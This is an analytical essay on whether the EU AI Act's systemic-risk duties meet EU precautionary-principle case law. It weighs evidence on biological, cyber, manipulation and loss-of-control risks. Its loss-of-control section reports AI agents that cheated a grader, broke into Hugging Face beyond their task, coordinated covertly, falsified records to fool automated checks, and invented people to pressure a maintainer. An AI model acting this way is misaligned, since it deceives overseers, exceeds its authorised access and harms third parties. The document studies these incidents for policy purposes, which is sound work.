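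Recital (g) is fairly weak evidence that the Code goes beyond the Act, though a critic in Meta's position might cite it because Article 55 does not mention precaution. The Act already requires companies to deal with foreseeable effects, and it is difficult to decide what is reasonably foreseeable without looking at trends. The recital also applies only to identifying risks, so it can keep a risk on the list but does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. Extrapolation also needs some data to start from, and the phrase "complete assessment" suggests that signatories can usually manage a partial one.

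Recital (c) partly limits this by requiring assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risk. Where the two conflict, recital (i) favours the reading that best serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Recital (a) also makes it hard for a company to do less, because the company will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. It is hard to imagine a simple test doing that for a risk like loss of control.

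### What a provider must do when testing finds nothing

Even if tests show that a model is very poor at breaking into hospital software, the signatory still has to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must describe the safeguards it would need at the next risk tier and estimate when one of its models will reach that tier. After release, it has to monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe".

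If the risk meets the company's criteria with the margin included, the company does not have to add more safeguards against cyberattacks or delay the release. It still bears the costs of investigation and reporting, which may be considerable, but it does not have to make the product less useful.

The result has to be credible, though. If a model fails a test because the testers gave it poor tools, the failure is weak evidence about what the model can do. A company that looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

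A signatory can skip outside testing for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different scenarios and know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. The older model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A history without incidents can therefore help a provider, although it would not be enough on its own.

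Tests will miss some risks because nobody thought to look for them. To reduce their number, the Code requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions. A company still cannot mitigate a risk it has not identified, and the Act does not require it to foresee what no reasonable person could. If the harm then happens, its effects are actual and no longer need to be foreseeable. The signatory must normally send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days of learning of its model's involvement, depending on the kind of damage.

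## When does EU law treat a risk as too hypothetical to regulate?

The leading EU judgment on hypothetical risk is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a case about animal feed. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that the EU may act against a risk before anyone has proved that it is real, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. In this case, the judges were satisfied with little proof of the risk.

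### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to add very low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster and eat less. From the 1970s, many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance on to people, notably through food. The same antibiotics, or closely related ones, might then stop working against dangerous infections in people.

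On 17 December 1998 the Council banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market. One of the banned drugs was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The court accepted that nobody had proved a link between the additives and resistance in humans, according to its press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

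The scientific evidence was awkward for the Council, as Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin because of a report by its veterinary laboratory. In that report, the laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat to public health, since Danish doctors did not yet use the related human medicines, but it worried about what would happen if they started to. The Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before a full risk assessment. About a week later, Denmark produced a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could be transferred, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

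The Council banned the drug anyway. Pfizer went to court and accused the EU of chasing "zero risk" for political reasons. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he reasoned that a risk of resistance could not be ruled out and that the consequences for public health would be very serious. Pfizer lost the main case on 11 September 2002.

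### Where the judges drew the line

The court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available when the EU acts must adequately support the existence of the risk, though they need not be conclusive. In Pfizer's case, the judges pointed to three studies that suggested a link between virginiamycin and resistance in humans. They did not require the Council to wait for better studies, reasoning that precaution would have no purpose if the Council had to wait until the harm occurred.

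Pfizer also argued that any resistance would do little damage, because Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully and new antibiotics were on the way. The judges replied that resistance had appeared around the world and was almost impossible to reverse. An authority may therefore consider how severe and lasting a harm would be. The prospect of such harm helps to justify acting on incomplete evidence, but the court did not treat severity as a substitute for evidence.

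The court also separated the scientific and political parts of the decision. Experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the time allows, and a public authority then decides how much risk society should accept. The Council could overrule its scientific committee, but only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Segnana thinks this division is right because the committee's scientists have no political responsibility for the result.

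Under the Code, each signatory chooses its own acceptance criteria, so a company makes the first decision about how much risk the public should bear. The AI Office can presumably object to criteria that are too lax, but a judge who followed *Pfizer* might still find it odd that a private company makes this decision at all.

*Alpharma*, decided the same day, dealt with another of the banned drugs, bacitracin zinc. The EU had never asked the scientific committee about this drug in particular. It relied on research into the drug's class of antibiotics, and the court allowed it to treat the whole class alike.

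That reasoning gives some support to the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, which also regulates a class without first examining every member. The comparison is imperfect because drugs in one class tend to cause resistance in similar ways, whereas two models trained with the same amount of computation may have quite different abilities. But Alpharma lost a product, while a model provider only acquires duties, which it can try to avoid by rebutting the presumption.

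### How much discretion lawmakers have

Later judgments have mostly favoured the institutions. In *Gowan* (Case C-77/09, 2010), the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's restrictions on fenarimol, a fungicide that some scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the scientific assessment had been positive and the Commission had first proposed to approve fenarimol without restrictions.

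The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticizes the ruling because the Court accepted the Commission's appeal to precaution without checking the Commission's analysis. The criticism is fair, because the ban on measures based on purely hypothetical risks is much weaker if judges do not examine how an authority got from the evidence to its decision.

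The case closest to the AI Act is probably the European Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010). Afton made MMT, a fuel additive that contains manganese, and challenged an EU directive's limit on its use. The Parliament and the Council had added the limit without a proposal from the Commission. The studies were inconclusive, but the Court upheld the limit. It held that lawmakers may restrict a product despite inconclusive studies if real harm to public health remains likely should the risk materialise, provided that the restriction is objective and does not discriminate.

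The lawmakers also added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not examine them. That alone would not make Article 55 invalid, because the Court held in *Afton* that the Commission's impact assessment in that case did not bind the Parliament or the Council. The Parliament and the Council would still have to show that they had considered the relevant facts.

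In *Case C-616/17* (2019), known as *Blaise*, French prosecutors had charged a group of activists with damaging containers of weedkiller. The activists argued that the EU's pesticide law was too lax to satisfy the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supply the safety studies for their own products. The European Court of Justice found no manifest error, meaning no obvious mistake of assessment, in the duties lawmakers had placed on companies seeking approval. A law can therefore rely on a company's own tests and still count as precautionary, at least where a public authority checks them.

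*Blaise* also limits what a challenger can use as evidence. ClientEarth's *Environmental activists access EU court by breaking the law* explains that the Court judged the pesticide law by its own characteristics, not by how officials had applied it to one chemical. An AI company could not overturn Article 55 just by showing that the AI Office had treated one of its models unreasonably; it would have to challenge that decision.

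The institutions sometimes lose in court. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes precaution as an "inner limit" on their broad discretion, which can also count against a decision that is too permissive. In 2007 the lower court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden complained. In 2018 it annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting, as its own guidance required.

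### The Commission's conditions for precaution

That guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*, the Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism", and the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the text. In *Pfizer*, the court largely endorsed the Communication's principles.

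The conditions fit the systemic-risk duties unevenly:

| Condition | What it requires | How the systemic-risk duties compare |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evaluation | An assessment as complete as possible, with the uncertainty identified at each stage where possible | Mostly happens later, when providers assess each model |
| Proportionality | Measures in proportion to the chosen level of protection | Much of the burden is testing and reporting; stronger measures depend on the risk |
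| Non-discrimination and consistency | Equal application, in line with similar measures already taken | The same duties for European and foreign providers; makers of medicines and pesticides also supply safety data |
| Costs and benefits | An examination of what action and inaction would bring | The 2021 impact assessment came before the model rules |
| Review | Changes as scientific knowledge improves | The Commission must update the thresholds when technology requires it, and the AI Office reviews the Code |
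| Burden of proof | Possible transfer to the producer, case by case | Falls on every provider in the class |

The duties are weakest on the condition that regulators examine costs and benefits. The fipronil ruling shows that judges can enforce this condition, but they did so against the Commission, which had set it out in its own Communication. The Communication does not bind the Parliament and the Council in the same way, so the lack of such an examination matters less for Article 55 than it would for a later Commission decision to restrict a model.

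It is less clear whether Article 55 fits the Communication's limits on shifting the burden of proof. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the Communication, people who think a product is dangerous normally have to prove it, except with products such as medicines and pesticides. An authority acting on precaution may ask the producer to prove that there is no danger, but it must decide this case by case and cannot extend the demand to all products. Article 55 seems more general because it applies to a whole class of models. However, it also requires less, since a provider has to assess and mitigate risks but does not have to prove that its model is harmless.

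The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle, but reported that most experts do not think it calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof.

### Why the test applies to the AI Act only by analogy

The Act does not name the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals. The Code does, but it is voluntary and cannot change the Act's legal basis. Lawmakers adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely within the internal market. *Pfizer*, by contrast, was about farm policy and human health.

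For some systemic risks the difference hardly matters. A model that helped someone spread a disease would threaten public health, the area where the courts have applied the precautionary principle most readily. *Afton* also supports applying the principle here, because the EU limited MMT under the same internal-market power, then Article 95 and now Article 114. Under Article 114, the Commission must also aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety and consumers, and take account of new scientific facts.

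The analogy is weaker for fundamental rights and for society as a whole, which the definition of systemic risk also covers. Researchers cannot measure damage to public debate the way they measure resistant bacteria in a laboratory. Judges might prefer to rely on proportionality, which requires all EU legislation to be suitable and necessary for its aim. They would probably look at much of the same evidence, and they usually overturn lawmakers' broad policy choices only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

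A provider can no longer ask the courts to annul the Act directly, because the deadline passed in 2024. It would have to wait for a Commission decision against it, such as a fine, and then argue that Article 55 was invalid from the start. The court would ask what lawmakers could reasonably have believed when they adopted the Act in 2024. Newer experiments would count for more in a dispute over a recent Commission decision. The Act also sets an evidence requirement for some of these decisions. After evaluating a model, the Commission can request new safeguards only if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

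### Which speculative harms would the courts exclude?

The courts would not exclude a harm merely because it has not happened yet. Denmark took this position on virginiamycin when doctors were not yet using the medicines that the laboratory wanted to protect. EU law therefore did not oblige lawmakers to adopt the Center for Data Innovation's proposal for duties aimed mainly at observed risks, though they could have chosen to.

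A missing probability estimate would not normally make a risk too hypothetical to regulate. In *Pfizer*, the court upheld the ban on virginiamycin even though the scientific committee had wanted numbers and did not get them. However, the court held that a risk involves some probability of harm, so the institutions need a reason to think that the harm could occur. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. That range is too wide for a useful calculation, but lawmakers could still decide that the danger is worth guarding against. Their decision would be much harder to defend if the experts had no basis for the range.

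The courts would exclude a risk if nothing showed that its mechanism worked, however frightening the scenario. Such a risk is the closest match to the "mere conjecture" that the judges rejected. But the judges did not demand a complete demonstration. Virginiamycin would cause the feared harm only if bacteria became resistant in animals, the resistance reached people, and treatment then failed. Rat experiments and studies of bacteria could support parts of that sequence without showing how often the whole sequence would occur.

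Evidence about AI could be similarly partial. Good trial evidence that a chatbot helps with one laboratory step would move the biological risk somewhat beyond conjecture. A scenario whose every step relied on an untested assumption would be much easier to challenge, even if the Code required companies to consider it. The outcome therefore depends on the evidence for each risk, and a court could accept the duty to assess cyber offence but doubt a demand to guard against a more remote risk.

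A duty to investigate should also require less evidence than a ban. Under a ban, Pfizer lost its EU market for virginiamycin as a feed additive, whereas a provider whose tests find little danger can release its model after paying for the tests. Proportionality becomes a harder question if the Commission wants to keep a model off the market.

### Is the Act really risk-based?

Some scholars make a related criticism that does not depend on *Pfizer*. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, do not follow its stated risk-based approach. He supports risk-based regulation and thinks careful implementation can correct the faults.

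The threshold is the easiest part of the model rules to criticise as not risk-based, since training computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities and does not reflect its users or safeguards. The duties follow risk more closely, because the Code makes safeguards depend on the result of the assessment. "Risk-based" is the lawmakers' own description of their method, and failing to meet it is a policy flaw. It would make Article 55 invalid only if the duties were also disproportionate or lacked a factual basis.

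Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes a more favourable view. He reads the Act as balancing precaution and proportionality, with bans on the worst uses and progressively lighter rules for the rest. He compares the middle of this scale to the safety-engineering principle that a company should reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But he bases the argument mainly on the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems, so it supports the rules for general-purpose models only indirectly.

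Teichmann's engineering principle would still be a sensible way to read Article 55. If a cheap filter stops a model from giving detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, the provider should install it even if such an attack is unlikely. Withholding the model to remove a tiny remaining risk would be much harder to justify. He acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable harm to rights such as privacy, and that deciding how much to accept takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

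## How strong is the evidence for the four risks the Code names?

A judge who followed *Pfizer* would ask whether the scientific data adequately support the existence of each risk. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the data were much thinner when the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 than they are now, because most of the important evidence has appeared since then.

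| When | Evidence | Risk | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025, results in February 2026 | Laboratory trial with 153 novices | Biological | Outside researchers |
| November 2025 | Espionage campaign that used an AI model | Cyber offence | The model's developer |
| April 2026 | A model completes a 32-step simulated network attack | Cyber offence | UK government testers |
| 2026 | System cards on weapons thresholds | Chemical and biological | The models' developer |
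| June 2026, with a follow-up in September | Persuasion experiments with 6,923 people | Manipulation | University and UK government researchers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Loss of control, cyber offence | The developer and outside investigators |
| July 2026 | Agents act against real people during UK tests | Loss of control, cyber offence | The institute that ran the tests |
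| September 2026 | OpenAI rates a model "Critical" | Cyber offence | The model's developer |

Three of these rows rest entirely on a developer's account of its own models. A developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also has a commercial interest in what it reports. A frightening result can help advertise the model, but it can also delay the launch. The bias could go either way, so it would be wrong to discount all such reports automatically.

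*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt at a shared expert view. Its more than 90 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for doubting such forecasts. It appeared in February 2026, so it does not cover that summer's incidents.

### What a model adds to existing dangers

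Much of what a chatbot can explain about poisons or hacking is already in textbooks and on websites, so researchers try to isolate the marginal risk, the risk that the model adds.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs attempt a difficult laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 50 succeed. If they also had a chatbot, 70 would succeed. The chatbot multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and adds 20 successes. If five amateurs in a million could complete the procedure without it, the same multiplier would add two successes per million. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing the multiplier, the baseline success rate, and the number of people who would try.

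The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each new model raises the success rate by 10 percent, each release looks harmless next to its predecessor, but the rate is 61 percent higher after five releases. A company that compares its model only with rival products will miss this.

Marginal risk is most useful as a measure for weapons, hacking and persuasion, where people were already doing harm without AI. It is less useful for loss of control, a risk that doesn't exist without the model.

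### Biological and chemical weapons

The main fear is that someone with little training uses a model as a tutor to suggest a method, explain each step and work out why an experiment failed. To cause a disaster, the person must still obtain the materials, do the work by hand, make enough of the agent and release it. A model is dangerous in this way only if lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops people.

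In July 2025 the evidence on biological risk came mostly from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had outscored experts on questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But most public studies with human participants had asked them only to plan or look things up, and the few that put people in a laboratory were either very short or had at most ten participants. Citing Bengio and colleagues, Hong and colleagues add that even in early 2026 researchers had done little to find out whether models that score well on tests also help people do laboratory work.

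Their own trial, the largest of its kind, began two weeks before the Commission published the Code. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

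This design measures marginal risk directly, because the two groups differed only in whether they could use the chatbots. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). These results show no sign that the chatbots helped, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a benefit.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if the chatbots had doubled the odds of success.

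Most of the other results slightly favour the chatbots. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 69 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people succeeded in the chatbot group than in the internet group.

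Hong and colleagues then combined the results from the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that using AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be about a quarter fewer successes or more than two and a half times as many. This range is consistent with both scepticism and concern, but it makes a tenfold effect from mid-2025 AI models on novices very unlikely.

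The participants' own opinions of the chatbots were less favorable. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Chatbot users considered the chatbots less helpful in week eight than in week two, while people without access increasingly believed they were missing out. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

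The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. It was also harder, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone else for help or continue past eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. One of their two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They consulted it on parts of the design but gave it no authority over the design.

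Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, sound more alarming. The company treats its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons as reached, but not its threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic made both judgements about its own models.

The trial and the system cards can both be right, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and Anthropic was assessing models released up to a year later. The user's training also matters. A model that gives a novice little help might give a lot to someone with laboratory training, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

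The trial and the companies also apply different standards of proof. A trial tests for an effect that chance is unlikely to explain. When a company treats a threshold as reached, it may mean only that it can no longer safely assume otherwise. The trial's interval does not rule out even a doubling of success, and a cautious company would want safeguards against that. Most company evaluations also test what a model knows or can plan, and Hong and colleagues think such tests may overestimate how useful it is in a physical laboratory.

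The biological risk is still speculative in two senses. First, the disaster has not happened. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk, counted it among the dangers without a visible "warning shot" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Second, nobody knows how many people would try or how often they would succeed. Models help with parts of the work, which is some evidence for the mechanism, but in the only large trial they did not help novices finish it. The trial did not test chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, where obtaining the material may matter more than skill.

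### Cyber offence

A model could help an attacker find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and move from one computer to the next. A weak attacker might carry out attacks that used to take an expert, and a strong one could attack many more targets at once. The harm is familiar, since criminals were locking hospitals out of their records long before chatbots existed, but it is unclear how much AI adds to it.

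The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026, after the Code appeared, a model completed all 32 steps for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attack with many steps is hard because small failure rates multiply. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30 percent chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 96 percent at each one:

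0.963³² ≈ 0.30

A model that succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time would complete the whole attack only about 3 percent of the time, but raising its success rate per step to 99 percent would raise that to 72 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry, but they illustrate how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does. A company that waits for its model to succeed in a whole attack may therefore get very little warning.

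Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be below 10 percent or above 60. And a simulated network may lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real one.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. Outsiders cannot see all the records behind this account, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing because the company was admitting that spies had misused its product. How much risk the model added is less clear, because experienced spies could already break into networks and the model may mainly have saved them time and labour.

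In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk policy. OpenAI, which sells the model, was judging what it could do. The classification is not evidence that anyone has used the model to cause serious damage.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is stronger evidence of ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models got into the company's production systems during internal tests in July 2026. Whatever caused the behaviour, models have now carried out a complicated attack outside a simulation. But OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, concluded that those filters would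 probably have blocked many of the actions.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first, and nobody has shown which side will gain more. The risk is real either way, but the answer affects how much harm to expect.

Cyber offence is the least speculative of the four risks. Models have contributed to real intrusions, and testers have observed them carry out attacks from beginning to end. No AI-driven attack on the scale the Act addresses, such as one that disables hospitals across several countries, is publicly known. There is still no reliable way to estimate the probability of one.

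### Loss of control

The Code's loss-of-control risk covers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the most extreme scenario, they never regain control. For people to lose control, a model would have to pursue an aim its operators did not intend, be able to act on it, and get past the people or systems that should stop it.

In July 2025, the case for this risk rested mostly on arguments and on experiments in which researchers put models in artificial situations and watched for bad behaviour. A year later, it also included two large unstaged incidents.

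The first was the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, on a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw an agent had to exploit could not be exploited as intended.

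Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found each other through a channel OpenAI had not authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up work and took instructions from a few coordinating agents. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that the attack had a rather mundane purpose, which was to make the program that would score the agents' answers accept a cheat. METR's software examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 of them mentioned getting information about the scoring program or access to it. The agents assumed that this program would check how they had obtained an answer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a universal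 cheat within four hours. They could have submitted it and stopped, because OpenAI had not set up a check on how they obtained their answers.

The agents often noted in their written reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside the task. This seldom changed what they did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. It found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents put far more effort into fooling automated checks, including by falsifying some records of their own actions in small trials.

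The investigation had limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although METR said it had marked in the text every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material because there was so much of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

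The second incident happened two weeks later at AISI. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

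Mythos 5 did something of this kind in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and instructions it had left behind.

### A failure of test security, or an early case?

One reading is that these incidents were mainly failures of test security. OpenAI and AISI had both weakened the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. AISI had also given the agents access to the open internet without telling them what was off limits there, and its monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

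OpenAI also had warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, wiped the system the agents had used to leave messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. New agents were communicating again the next day.

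Ordinary precautions limited the damage. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and a sceptical maintainer protected the software project in the UK case. In both incidents the agents were trying to finish a test, and investigators did not find that they were trying to survive or gain power for its own sake.

The claim that the incidents were stunts is the weakest part of this reading. The incidents embarrassed the companies, and one had a real victim. In the UK case, a government institute disclosed what had happened and admitted shortcomings in its own monitoring.

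These incidents can also be read as early cases of the risk the Code names. Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face or invent fake people. They did so to reach a goal, often after noting that it was against the rules. Impossible tasks made this more likely, but AISI found that some of its agents behaved this way even when they had instructions for solving the challenge properly. Open internet access and missing filters made the actions possible, but they don't explain why an agent would choose them.

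METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The UK case mostly involved a different developer's model, so a quirk in OpenAI's training cannot explain both cases.

Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI's plans also go beyond security. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists alignment, the work of making models pursue what their developers intend, alongside containment, monitoring and incident response.

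The two readings explain different parts of the incident. Poor security explains how the agents reached a real company, while their training and goals must help explain why they tried. The security should be fixed, but the incident is also evidence about the agents.

The second reading is the better guide to whether the risk exists, because the Code is concerned with control and does not require sinister motives. OpenAI failed to direct its agents for several days, but it does not seem to have lost the ability to shut them down. Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. However, OpenAI has reported that agents broke further into its systems after 13 July, a period METR did not examine, so the public record on this point is incomplete.

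Experts also disagree about whether the intrusion counts as loss of control. Some told Soares that it illustrated loss of control as well as cyberattack, while Touzet, in the same article, still listed loss of control among the risks without a visible warning shot. They may be using the term differently. The intrusion was a temporary loss of control over a test, but if the term means agents that nobody can stop, there has been no such case.

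Loss of control in that extreme sense therefore remains speculative, since it has not happened and nobody can credibly estimate its probability. The evidence for the mechanism is much stronger than it was in July 2025. Agents have pursued unauthorised aims, cooperated without permission and got past automated controls. No public evidence shows that they can hold out for long against people determined to stop them. AISI does not yet know how far its agents treated the situation as fictional, or how often they would act this way outside a test.

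### Harmful manipulation

The fourth risk is that someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, or of a few people who make important decisions. Unlike a poster, a model can respond to each person's doubts, and it can hold millions of conversations at once.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) gave early reasons to expect models to be good at persuasion. A model can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it doesn't get tired, and it often costs less than a person. The argument then rested mostly on what the technology could do in principle. Later experiments suggested that some models could match ordinary people recruited online, but none had beaten skilled persuaders under strong incentives.

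*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

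| Persuader | Average shift, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still outperformed them. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it as slow and brief as a human. The advantage therefore seems to come from volume. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12.

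The marginal risk, then, seems to come more from how much argument a model can produce than from how clever the argument is. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a partner was making things up. That is the most worrying finding, because a campaign willing to lie would lose little persuasiveness by doing so.

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said. But persuading someone to support a children's charity is hardly harmful manipulation. The experiment measured an ability to persuade, which people could use for good or harm.

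The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The experiments did not measure votes, and persuading people in a real election is much harder. The participants were paid to talk for a quarter of an hour, while most voters ignore most political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which campaign messages had only modest effects, and they suggest that how many people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

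Rough arithmetic shows why reach matters. Suppose one in a hundred of an election's ten million voters has such a conversation and, generously, that a one-point shift on the attitude scale wins one vote per hundred people. The conversations would win about 12,900 votes if people voted immediately afterwards, and about 1,900 if they voted many months later. Neither number would change most national elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

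A campaign could also repeat the conversations shortly before polling day, or people might consult a chatbot about politics every week. The experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off as people grew tired of them. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not help. Earlier research found that labels on AI-written messages did not make them less persuasive, and Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface made a similar point to Soares.

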